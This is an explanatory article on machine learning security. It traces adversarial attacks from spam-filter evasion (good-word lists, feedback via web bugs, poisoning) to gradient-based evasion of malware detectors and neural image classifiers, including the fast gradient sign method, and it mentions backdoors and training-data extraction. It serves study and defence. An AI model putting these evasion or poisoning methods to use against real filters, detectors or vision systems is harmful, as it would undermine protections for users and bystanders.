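# Machine learning security: how adversarial examples opened a field about fooling models whose code is correct and whose inputs are authentic

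## Learned models, and what an attacker can do to them

Machine learning security is the study of attacks that exploit what a model has learned, or how it learns, and of defences against them. The usual example is a stop sign with a few black and white strips stuck on it. A human driver sees a stop sign with some graffiti and stops, but the vision system of a self-driving car classifies the same sign as a speed limit. The camera delivers a clear picture, the data link carries it unaltered, and the software runs as its programmers wrote it. The fault lies in what the vision system learned about signs from its training photographs, and the attacker chose the strips to trigger that fault.

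Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, did this to a real stop sign, though they fooled a model they had built, not a car on sale. A car that also carried a map of known stop signs might have stopped anyway. The weakness has lasted, as an experiment in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) shows. With two printed paper bars on a Speed Limit 35 sign, four standard models, each tested at four distances, identified the sign correctly in only 6 of 16 tests.

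In the interview *Heroes of Deep Learning* (insideHPC, 2017), Ian Goodfellow, then a researcher at Google Brain, proposed treating such cases as a third kind of computer security problem, which he called machine learning security. The two older kinds are attacks that make a computer run the wrong code and attacks that fake the sender of a message.

### Classifiers, loss and gradients

Much of the research concerns classifiers, which are functions that take an input and return one label from a fixed list. For a sign reader, the input is an image, which a computer stores as numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. The classifier uses arithmetic on these numbers to compute a probability for every label, perhaps 97% for "stop" and 2% for "yield", and returns the most probable label.

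The arithmetic depends on the model's parameters, usually written θ. The simplest classifiers have one parameter, or weight, for each pair of pixel and label. The program computes a label's score by multiplying each pixel by its weight for that label and adding up the results. A neural network chains many such steps and can have millions of parameters or more. Training, rather than a programmer, sets their values.

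Training needs a collection of examples with known labels and a loss, which is a number measuring how wrong the model is on an example. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. For a picture of a stop sign, the loss is about 0.1 if the model gave "stop" a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if it gave 1%. To reduce the average loss, the training algorithm repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss, a list showing how fast the loss would rise if each parameter were increased, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

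An attacker can hold the parameters fixed and calculate how the loss depends on the input instead. The resulting gradient has one entry per pixel, and it points in the direction in which a small change to the image, of a given length, raises the loss most. If an image had just two pixels and the gradient were (3, −1), brightening the first pixel by 0.01 would add about 0.03 to the loss, darkening the second by 0.01 would add about 0.01, and doing both would add about 0.04. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that backpropagation, the standard routine for computing gradients in training, also computes this one efficiently. Anyone with a copy of the model can therefore find the most damaging small changes with little computation.

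An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer follows a different gradient, that of the wrong label's probability. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives the example of an airplane picture, which the attacker changes slightly in the direction that makes "cat" more probable.

### The assumption that attackers break

None of this shows up in an ordinary test score, because the score relies on an assumption that underlies nearly all of machine learning. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, distinguishes a model's error on its training data from its expected error on new data. Nobody can compute the expected error exactly, so developers estimate it on a test set that they kept out of training. The estimate is sound if the training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, which is called the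 i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption. Without this assumption or another in its place, a good test score implies nothing about performance elsewhere.

In the keynote *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) recalled that models used to make so many mistakes on ordinary data that few researchers were interested in mistakes caused on purpose. That changed around 2013, when models began to match people on several benchmarks.

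An attacker breaks the "identical" half of the assumption by choosing unusual inputs. The stickered sign comes from a distribution that the training photographs didn't represent. Random testing is a poor way to find such inputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker can find it more or less directly by following the gradient.

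The independence assumption is even easier to break, because an attacker can find one mistake and send it repeatedly. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, considers a classifier that gets 2% of ordinary images wrong and an attacker who may submit 10,000 images. The attacker submits ordinary test images until the classifier gets one wrong, which takes 50 tries on average, and then submits that image for the remaining 9,950. The attacker thus raises the error rate to about 99.5% without altering an image or computing a gradient.

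Making the model more accurate helps less than one would expect. If the ordinary error rate is r and the attacker gets m tries, the error rate under attack is roughly (m − 1/r)/m. For any r above zero, this approaches 100% as m grows. Keeping the attacker's success rate to 5% over 10,000 tries would require an ordinary error rate of about one in ten thousand, which is probably out of reach for many tasks because some inputs are ambiguous. Adding randomness to the answers does not solve the problem either. If the model gives the wrong label more often than not on even one input, the attacker can keep submitting that input and succeed more than half the time. Goodfellow concluded that a defence would need a model that keeps changing after deployment, but he presented this as a direction to explore and gave only a toy demonstration.

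### Where attacks enter

Goodfellow's keynote describes machine learning as a pipeline in which a training algorithm turns training data into parameters, and the model then uses those parameters to turn new inputs into outputs. An attacker can target each point in this pipeline.

The earliest point of attack is the training data. In poisoning, the attacker adds or alters some of the training examples, and the model learns the wrong thing from them. In one variety, the backdoor, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data, say a yellow square on pictures of stop signs labelled "speed limit", and later puts the same pattern on a real stop sign so that the model misreads it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official US taxonomy of attacks, notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data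 and the later inputs.

The parameters are a target because they can retain traces of the training data. Goodfellow cites a case in which researchers recovered social security numbers from a trained language model. Membership inference, a more modest attack, reveals only whether a given record was in the training set. Even that can be harmful if the training set was, for instance, a clinic's patient list.

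Attackers can also steal a model without breaking into anything. They send it inputs, record the outputs, and train their own model to give the same answers. A good copy has commercial value, and it makes the other attacks easier because the attackers can compute gradients on it and study it for as long as they like.

Evasion is an attack on a trained model through its inputs. The training data are clean and the parameters are unchanged. The attacker controls only the inputs and wants the model to produce a wrong output. Adversarial examples, including the stop sign, are evasion attacks.

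Vassilev and colleagues also sort attacks by whether they compromise availability, integrity or privacy, categories taken from the rest of computer security. The same type of attack can fall into more than one of these categories. Poisoning, for example, can make a model useless to everybody, which is an availability failure, or wrong about a few chosen cases, which is an integrity failure. The taxonomy does not cover break-ins to the servers on which a model runs, which they leave to conventional cybersecurity.

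### Threat models

Whether any of these attacks is worth worrying about depends on who might carry it out. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence, arguing that without one, a security claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attacker with no limits could rewrite the model's parameters, or replace the stop sign with a real speed limit sign.

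Attackers have different goals. An untargeted attacker is satisfied with any mistake, while a targeted attacker needs a specific one. To get through a door guarded by face recognition, for example, an intruder must be misidentified as someone on the access list. In malware detection, the attacker usually cares only about making a malicious program pass as harmless. Sometimes attackers have little motive. Carlini and colleagues concede that few real attackers could make money by causing self-driving cars to misread signs, though researchers often use the example.

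What the attacker can change, and how often, matters as much. Goodfellow compares two cases. In the first, an intruder wears glasses with a printed pattern meant to fool the face recognition system at a guarded entrance. Each failed attempt risks arrest, so the intruder has little chance to search for a pattern that works, and a low error rate is an effective deterrent. If the system is on sale, though, the intruder can buy one and search at home. In the second case, a website screens uploads for faked images with a detector that is right 99% of the time. Anyone can upload dozens of fakes from anonymous accounts and see which get through. A single fake that gets through can spread widely, and it will look more credible because it passed the check.

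Researchers classify attacks as white-box or black-box according to what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only limited access, such as the model's answers. Goodfellow reserves "black-box" for an attacker with no information about the model, and complains that papers use the term for many different degrees of access. The attacker may or may not know the training algorithm or be able to send trial inputs, and may see the full probabilities or only the winning label. Some authors call the cases in between grey-box. A black-box result is hard to interpret without knowing what information and access the experiment gave the attacker.

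Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a security rule named after the author of an 1883 work, defenders assume that the enemy knows how the system works. This is the argument for testing models against white-box attacks, even though most real attackers don't have the parameters. The defender may keep a small secret, as a cryptographer keeps a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can deduce it by querying the system. A model that withstands every white-box attack within some limit will also withstand every black-box attack within that limit, but the reverse does not hold.

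If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. Real defenders mostly have to deploy first, though, and the attacker can then study what they deployed. Goodfellow gives this as the main reason the problem remained unsolved.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Goodfellow coined the term "adversarial example" and admits that researchers have never agreed on its meaning. He prefers a definition that first appeared in the OpenAI post he co-wrote, in which an adversarial example is an input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". He draws three consequences from this definition.

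The input need not be a slightly altered version of a normal one. Goodfellow gives the example of a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". He had not altered the picture, but he had deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model, and that is enough under his definition.

The second consequence is that the standard for a mistake is correct behaviour rather than human perception. People are often the best available judges of what a picture shows, but optical illusions fool them too, and a model could in principle be harder to fool than a person.

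The third is that an attempt may fail. An input designed to fool a model is still an adversarial example if the model gets it right. This lets researchers talk about a model's error rate on adversarial examples, which would always be 100% if only the successes counted.

Other definitions are narrower. Vassilev and colleagues describe adversarial examples as inputs that resemble an original sample but change the model's prediction, which drops the first and third consequences. The narrow version reflects how most experiments work. To score a model on an arbitrary image, someone has to label the image, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. If the attacker may change each pixel of a labelled photograph only by a small amount, written ε (epsilon), the old label still applies and a computer can do the scoring. Goodfellow calls this a toy game, useful for basic research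 because it is clear and hard to win, but warns against treating it as a model of real attacks. An attacker disguising a malicious program has no reason to keep the changes small, because the altered program only has to get past the detector and still do its damage.

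## Fooling spam filters and malware detectors, 2002 to 2012

Some of the first attacks on learned models that researchers studied closely came from spammers. Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2018) dates the first major research on such attacks to 2004, though many papers start the history a decade later.

In 2002, Matsumoto and colleagues made fake fingerprints from plastic-like materials and used them to mislead identity recognition systems. A fake fingerprint is designed to cause a mistake, but the attacker copies a pattern that the system is right to look for. Spammers' attacks were closer to the stop sign attack, because they exploited the statistics that a filter had learned from its training mail.

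### How a filter weighs words

The most popular filters of the time used naive Bayes, a method that counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. A word's weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies:

weight = ln [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

If "free" is eight times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, its weight is ln 8, or about +2.1. If "thanks" is twice as common in legitimate mail, its weight is about −0.7. The filter adds up the weights of a message's words and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Classifiers that add up fixed weights are called linear.

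Suppose a filter blocks messages that score above 1.5. A message whose only non-neutral words are "free" (+2.1) and "prize" (+1.8) scores 3.9, so the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds "meeting" (−0.9), "thanks" (−0.7) and "invoice" (−0.9). The score falls to 1.4 and the message passes, although the reader still sees the offer of a free prize.

The attack works because "meeting" lowers the score by the same amount in any message. Graham-Cumming (2004) wrote in a mailing-list post, *spam classification breaker*, that naive filters will accept a good word wherever it appears. A spammer can instead use fewer bad words. Misspelling "free" so that the filter doesn't recognise it would lower the score to 1.8, and adding "thanks" would then be enough to get the message through.

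### Finding the good words

This spammer knew the filter's weights, but it was unclear whether a real one could. Paul Graham, a programmer who had popularised Bayesian filtering, argued in December 2002 that the most useful words differed for each recipient. They were the names of friends or terms from the recipient's work, which he said a spammer could not know.

John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, attacked his own program in a talk at the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) summarises the results. When he added random words to a short spam, only 0.04% of the messages got through. He then gave the attacker feedback with a web bug, a remote image that alerts the sender when the recipient's mail program downloads it to display the message. He sent 10,000 spams with random words to a single user and trained a second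 Bayesian filter on the ones that got through. This produced a small set of words that could get a spam past the first filter.

Graham-Cumming considered the attack impractical, and blocking remote images stops it. Atwood, in *POPFile vs. POPFile*, pointed out that an update to Windows XP had just made Outlook Express block them by default for unknown senders. But spammers could also attack without feedback. Graham-Cumming collected uncommon words from web pages near his own email address, and his filter treated around 40% of them as purely legitimate. This worked less well than the web bug, but it was practical, and it weakened Graham's argument that a spammer could not guess a recipient's vocabulary.

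### Filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) assumed instead that the spammer knows everything about the filter. It described filtering as a game with penalties for both sides. In one version, the spammer earned 20 points for each spam delivered and lost one point for each word added, so adding more than 20 words to a message always produced a net loss. The filter lost one point for letting a spam through and at least 10 for blocking a legitimate message.

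The researchers tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. With the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages when nobody tampered with them, and all 481 once the spammer could add words.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the spammer's best strategy. For each incoming message, it estimates the probability that a spammer disguised some other message as this one, and counts that probability as evidence of spam. When the spammer added words, this filter missed 93 spams and blocked no legitimate messages, whereas the ordinary filter had blocked two. It missed 164 spams, compared with the ordinary filter's 408, when the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead.

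The improvement depends on the generous assumptions that the filter's designers know the spammer's costs and strategy, and that the spammer doesn't know they have changed the filter. When the researchers let both sides keep adapting in the word-adding version, the game never settled, and the filter's performance swung between two levels. Words that the spammer used heavily became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and after the next round of training they stopped being signs of spam.

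### Attacking with yes-or-no answers

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that a spammer has full knowledge of the filter. They asked what a spammer could do with just a test account, sending messages to it and seeing which ones the filter blocked. The spammer's aim was to get a message through with as few changes as possible to the preferred text.

Their algorithm starts from a legitimate message that passes the filter and lists the words in which it differs from the preferred spam. It then undoes these differences one by one, keeping each reversal if the message still passes. Next it tries to replace two of the remaining differences with a single new one. It repeats both steps until neither produces an improvement.

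Lowd and Meek proved that, against any linear filter of this kind, the resulting message has at most twice as many changes as the best possible one. If a message could pass with fewer than half as many changes, those changes would be more effective on average. At least one of them could replace the two weakest changes in the current message, so the algorithm would not have stopped. The number of test messages grows only polynomially with the number of words.

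A spammer can find a message that gets through with few changes without reconstructing the filter. This is much easier than working out whether a given word can ever affect the verdict, which is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a fast general method for it or for other problems in its class.

Lowd and Meek tested the attack on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which adjusts all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail. The median disguise took 23 changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy. No disguise took more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes, which was better than the attack's guarantee. These results exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the attack failed to get started.

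With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the attack also needed a median of 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. Restricting the search to 1,000 common words cut these medians to about 25,000 and 10,000 but made the disguises slightly longer.

A spammer sending many different messages would rather have a reusable list of good words. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), found such lists by adding dictionary words, one at a time, to a message that the filter only just blocked. Any word that got the message through was a good word. A longer procedure picked out the strongest ones. They compared both methods with guessing, by choosing words much more common in public text, such as news articles, than in an archive of spam. The table gives the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through.

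| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public text | 112 words, no test messages | 149 words, no test messages |
| First good words found | 59 words, 3,083 test messages | 20 words, 4,262 test messages |
| Strongest good words | 29 words, 61,982 test messages | 9 words, 68,987 test messages |

Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers were already using them.

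The number of test messages worth sending depends on how many people share the filter. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million spams delivered, but thought that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. A personal filter is therefore a poor target, even if the spammer could learn its owner's vocabulary.

### Spreading the weight

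In the worked example, the spammer had to lower the score by at least 2.4 points and needed three words. If no word had a weight below −0.25, the spammer would have needed ten. In general, the spammer needs at least as many words as the required drop divided by the size of the strongest negative weight. Spreading the evidence over many words therefore means the spammer needs more of them. It also makes misspelling less useful, because no single bad word adds much to the score.

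Lowd and Meek scaled the weights in their two filters so that adding words with a total weight of −1 would get the median blocked spam through. On this scale, the strongest good word had a weight of −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter but only −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam in ordinary use but was easier to fool. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger preference for small weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words. It was still easier to fool than naive Bayes, and shrinking the weights further would have made it less accurate on ordinary mail.

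Counting repeated words can undo the benefit. POPFile counted every occurrence of a word, and Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) showed how spammers could exploit this. If the filter in the example also counted repeats, writing "meeting" three times would lower the score to 1.2.

Malware detectors that inspect a program's code without running it are open to a similar attack. Biggio and Roli explain that the attacker can insert instructions that never execute, which change what the detector measures but not the damage the program can do. Removing instructions might break the program, so attackers mostly add them, as spammers add good words. This padding has no effect on a detector that runs the program and observes its behaviour.

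### Retraining and image spam

Frequent retraining was the only effective defence that Lowd and Meek found. Their word lists cut the amount of spam that the filters blocked by 63% to almost 100%, depending on the filter and the attack. After they retrained the filters on mail that included disguised spam, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attacks. Lowd and Meek called these experiments preliminary and assumed that defenders could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

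Retraining a filter on words does not help if the spammer stops using text. In 2005, some spammers put their message in an attached image, where text filters could not read it. According to Biggio and Roli, as image spam grew in 2006 and 2007, defenders began computing digital signatures of known spam images and blocking any image that matched. They also used optical character recognition to extract the text and pass it to the existing filters.

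The spammers responded by adding random noise to the images. The noise made each copy slightly different, which defeated signatures that depended on the exact file, and it also made the text hard for software to read. The images looked like CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites were using to keep out spammers' programs. Defenders then trained classifiers on low-level visual features of the images instead of trying to read the words. Image spam later declined, but spammers kept inventing other tricks.

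Image spam shows a limit of the game Dalvi and colleagues had analysed. Their improved filter could prepare for the spammer's best move from a fixed list of changes, such as adding words or substituting synonyms, but that list did not include moving the text into a picture.

### A taxonomy of attacks

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues tried to map the possible attacks in advance, classifying them along three axes. Their main example was an intrusion detection system, which monitors network traffic for signs of a break-in.

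The first is the attacker's influence, meaning whether the attack alters training. Barreno and colleagues used "causative" for attacks that do, which researchers now usually call poisoning, and "exploratory" for evasion and other attacks that don't. Lowd and Meek's attacks were exploratory. Graham-Cumming tried a causative attack on a filter that retrained on its own classifications, sending it spams that each contained a single made-up word. The new words diluted the statistics for real spam words and lowered their weights. The attack worked, but it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spams delivered.

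The second axis is the security property that the attack violates. Getting spam delivered violates integrity, and making the filter unusable violates availability. In 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd put common English words into spam that they used to train a filter. Graham-Cumming reports that in one test the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67%. A user who keeps losing legitimate mail may well switch the filter off. Barreno and colleagues noted that a model might reveal confidential training data, but a separate category for privacy was added only in later versions of the taxonomy.

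The third axis, specificity, runs from targeted to indiscriminate. An intruder's attack is targeted if one particular exploit has to get past the detector, and indiscriminate if any exploit will do.

Barreno and colleagues also calculated how many malicious data points a simple poisoning attack needs. They imagined a detector that accepts any traffic inside a sphere centred on the average of its training data, then retrains on whatever it accepted. The attacker wants to shift the sphere until it covers a forbidden point, so they repeatedly submit data just inside the edge nearest to that point. If the detector starts with N training points and the centre has to move by D times the sphere's radius, the attacker needs at least N(e^D − 1) points. With 1,000 initial points, moving the centre by three radii takes about 19,000 malicious points, but moving it by a tenth of a radius, enough to cover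 a target just outside the edge, takes only about 105.

### Hopes for nonlinear models

By about 2012, researchers had strong evidence that linear models were easy to evade. Nonlinear models looked more promising because in them the effect of a word can depend on the rest of the message. A nonlinear filter might treat "meeting" as a sign of legitimate mail only if the message doesn't mention a prize. A list of good words that works for one spam message might then fail for another, and a spammer would learn much less by testing words one at a time.

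Some theoretical work suggested that certain classifiers could be hard to evade. Barreno and colleagues observed that some algorithms translate inputs into an abstract space before classifying them, and that the translation is often hard to reason about. Even an attacker who knew the boundary in that space might find it computationally difficult to construct an input on the wrong side. Lowd and Meek gave the extreme example of a filter that passes only two messages. A spammer who knows one can find the other only by luck or an exponentially long search. No useful filter is that strict, however, and Lowd and Meek left the practical nonlinear cases open.

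Nonlinear models were also vulnerable to attacks on their training data. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) described an attack on a widely used type of classifier that can draw either straight or curved boundaries. The attack follows a gradient to find training points that increase the classifier's errors on test data, and it works with both kinds of boundary. In 2013, experiments refuted the remaining hope that nonlinear models would resist evasion.

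## Adversarial examples in neural networks, 2013 and 2014

The best evidence that nonlinear models could resist evasion came from a detector of malicious PDF files. Šrndić and Laskov (2013) designed the detector in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* to examine a file's structure instead of its content. A PDF is a tree of nested objects, and the detector recorded which paths the tree contained. For example, harmless files usually have a path to a page count, while malicious files often have a path to a script that runs when the file opens.

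Šrndić and Laskov then attacked several versions of their own detector. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector but could only add to a file. A decision tree, which classifies a file by a sequence of simple tests, was trivial to evade. They evaded a linear support vector machine (SVM) with the spammers' method of adding whatever the model weighted most strongly as harmless.

That method failed against an SVM with an RBF kernel, a nonlinear classifier that classifies files by their distance from training examples, so Šrndić and Laskov tried the most aggressive attack they could think of. They took the file that the detector most confidently classified as harmless and copied all its features into each of 5,000 malicious files. The nonlinear detector missed 28 of these files before the attack and 30 after it. The paper gives the success rate as 0.025%, although two in 5,000 is 0.04%.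 The same attack reduced the linear SVM's detection accuracy to about 50%.

They had no mathematical explanation for this resistance, but they attributed it to the nonlinearity. They reasoned that an attacker controls the structure of the file, while the classifier works with features produced by a transformation that is hard to invert.

### Following the gradient

The copying attack did not use the nonlinear model's own boundary. Biggio and Roli recall reading the paper and wondering what would happen if the attacker designed the attack for a nonlinear classifier. The attacker would not need to invert the transformation, because the gradient already shows which features to change. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, tested this idea in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013).

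The attack works on any classifier that computes a smooth score g(x) that is high for malicious files. It starts from a malicious file and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If a step changes the file too much, the attack moves it back to the limit of permitted change. The attack continues until the score stops falling, even after the classifier labels the file as harmless, because a defender could adjust the threshold slightly and catch a file that barely passes.

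For the RBF version of the SVM, the score is

g(x) = b + Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Here xᵢ is a training file, yᵢ is +1 if that file is malicious and −1 if it is legitimate, and αᵢ is the weight it received in training. The exponential shrinks with distance, at a rate set by γ, so nearby training files affect the gradient most. Following the gradient downhill therefore moves the file away from nearby malicious examples and towards nearby legitimate ones. Computing the gradient is no harder than computing the score.

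Biggio and colleagues split 500 malicious and 500 legitimate PDFs in half five different ways, each time training on one half and testing on the other. Their classifiers counted how often each of about 100 keywords, which label the objects in a file, appeared. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but remove none. The researchers set each classifier to raise false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate files and measured how many malicious files it missed.

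Adding five to ten keywords was enough to evade the linear SVM almost every time. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the same keyword until that keyword's count reached a cap of 100, then moved on to the next. The SVM with an RBF kernel was harder to evade, but it also missed more files as the attacker added keywords.

Neural networks at first seemed much more resistant. The networks in this experiment passed their final score through a function that squeezes it to a value g between 0 and 1. This function multiplies the gradient by g(1 − g). If g is 0.99999 for a file, that factor is about 0.00001. For many malicious files, the gradient was so close to zero that the attack could not start.

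The networks could still make mistakes, but following the gradient no longer led to them. Biggio and colleagues added a second term to the attack that favored files resembling known legitimate ones. This gave the search a direction even where the score was flat, and the attack then evaded the neural networks too. The term also helped against the RBF classifier, but it made attacks on the linear classifier less efficient because the search took a less direct route.

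The attacker did not need the target's parameters either. In a second set of tests, the attacker knew the type of classifier and the keywords it counted, but had only 100 files of their own. They sent these files to the target and trained a substitute model, or surrogate, on its outputs. Without the resemblance term, attacks designed on the surrogate succeeded only slightly less often than attacks designed on the target.

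These experiments refuted the general claim that nonlinearity protects a classifier, although they did not attack the original detector, which used structural paths instead of keyword counts. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks using PDFs, describes the experiments as the first to show that nonlinear malware detectors are vulnerable to evasion. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack themselves and, according to Biggio and Roli, reversed their earlier conclusion.

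### Changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) arrived at a similar method in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, though they were not studying malware or attackers. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group wanted to understand and visualise what image-recognition networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. They expected the changes to affect the background or the object's shape.

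For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the change r that solves this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r lying between 0 and 1

The length of the change, ‖r‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The exact minimum is hard to find for a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l), which penalises both a large change and a low probability for the wrong label. They varied c, which controls the balance between the two penalties, to find a small change that still produced the wrong label. They ran the search with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that computes many gradients.

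"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reported that, for every network and image tested, a barely visible change could make the network misclassify the image. Such changes made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the typical change per pixel (the root mean square) was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

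Random changes do far less damage than calculated ones. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images from MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits. The noise made the digits almost unreadable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Calculated changes about one-sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero.

A network can magnify a small change from layer to layer. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on this magnification for each of AlexNet's eight main layers. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. This shows that the network's design did little to rule out such growth, though it does not prove that any change really grows so much.

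Szegedy and colleagues found that some of these small changes also fooled networks other than the one for which they were calculated. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained two networks of different designs on the first half. They trained a third network, with the same design as the first network, on the second half. They then altered test images to fool the first network and showed them to the other two.

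| Test images | Error of a different design, same training half | Error of the same design, other training half |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest changes that fooled the first network (about 0.06) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same changes enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Both networks had error rates of about 2% on unaltered test images. The smallest changes therefore transferred only weakly to a network trained on different data, probably because they had barely crossed the first network's decision boundary. When the changes were enlarged, they caused many more errors than random noise of the same size.

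Transfer between two networks could also be stronger in one direction than the other. In another experiment, images altered to fool one network fooled a smaller one 20.3% of the time, while images altered to fool the smaller network fooled the larger one only 6.6% of the time. An attacker could still hope to fool a model without querying it, by training another model on similar data, finding changes that fooled that model, and enlarging them.

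### The fast gradient sign method

The L-BFGS search was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it in 2014 with a method that needs only one gradient. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on an image x whose correct label is y. If the attacker adds a small change η, then to a first approximation

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + Σ ηᵢ gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient's entry for pixel i. This treats the loss as a straight line over the short distance from x to x + η.

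Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. Since each pixel has its own term in the sum, the attacker can choose the best change for each one separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is to raise the pixel by ε, and if gᵢ is negative, to lower it by ε. The complete change is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. Only the signs matter, because even a pixel with a small gradient can contribute something at no extra cost. The loss rises by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values.

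The best-known example is a picture of a panda that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, labelled correctly with about 60% confidence. After a tiny change to the input, the network labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Goodfellow notes in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the image used for publication. The attack changed the more precise numbers fed directly into the network. It showed a weakness in the network, but someone who could only supply an ordinary image file could not have carried out that exact attack.

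Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small changes work because the effects of many pixels add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, an attacker who changes every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε × m × n.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Let the average weight be 0.01 and the change 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Then

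(1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9

If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the effects would cancel out. With weights all of size 0.01, the typical total would be

(1/255) × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.015

The calculated change shifts the score nearly 400 times as far as the random one, although both alter every input by the same amount. If the score is converted to a probability in the usual way for a linear classifier, adding 5.9 raises a probability of 3% to about 92%, while adding 0.015 leaves it at about 3%. This also explains why testing a model with random noise shows so little about how it will behave under attack.

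Neural networks are nonlinear, but designers make them behave nearly linearly over much of their range because this makes them easier to train. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together. Others use curved functions but are tuned to operate mostly where the curve is almost straight. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore predicted that an attack designed for a linear model would also work on neural networks, and they tested the prediction on several.

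| Model and data | Largest change per input | Error rate under attack | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (softmax) classifier, MNIST digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout neural network, MNIST digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Maxout is a type of network built from linear pieces, and CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The changes to the digits were much larger than the one to the panda. A change of 0.25 moved each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, but people could still read the digits easily.

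### Is linearity the cause?

Szegedy and colleagues had guessed that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets scattered among ordinary images, as rational numbers are scattered among the real numbers. These images would be extremely unlikely to appear in a test set, yet almost every test image would have one close to it. Other researchers suspected that deep networks were too nonlinear or had memorised quirks of their training data.

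Goodfellow and colleagues found evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets. They altered an image of a digit by varying amounts in the direction given by the fast gradient sign method and recorded the network's scores. The scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the network kept giving the wrong answer over a wide range of changes. Networks usually misclassified inputs far from the training data. According to Goodfellow, one network confidently classified about 70% of random noise images as horses.

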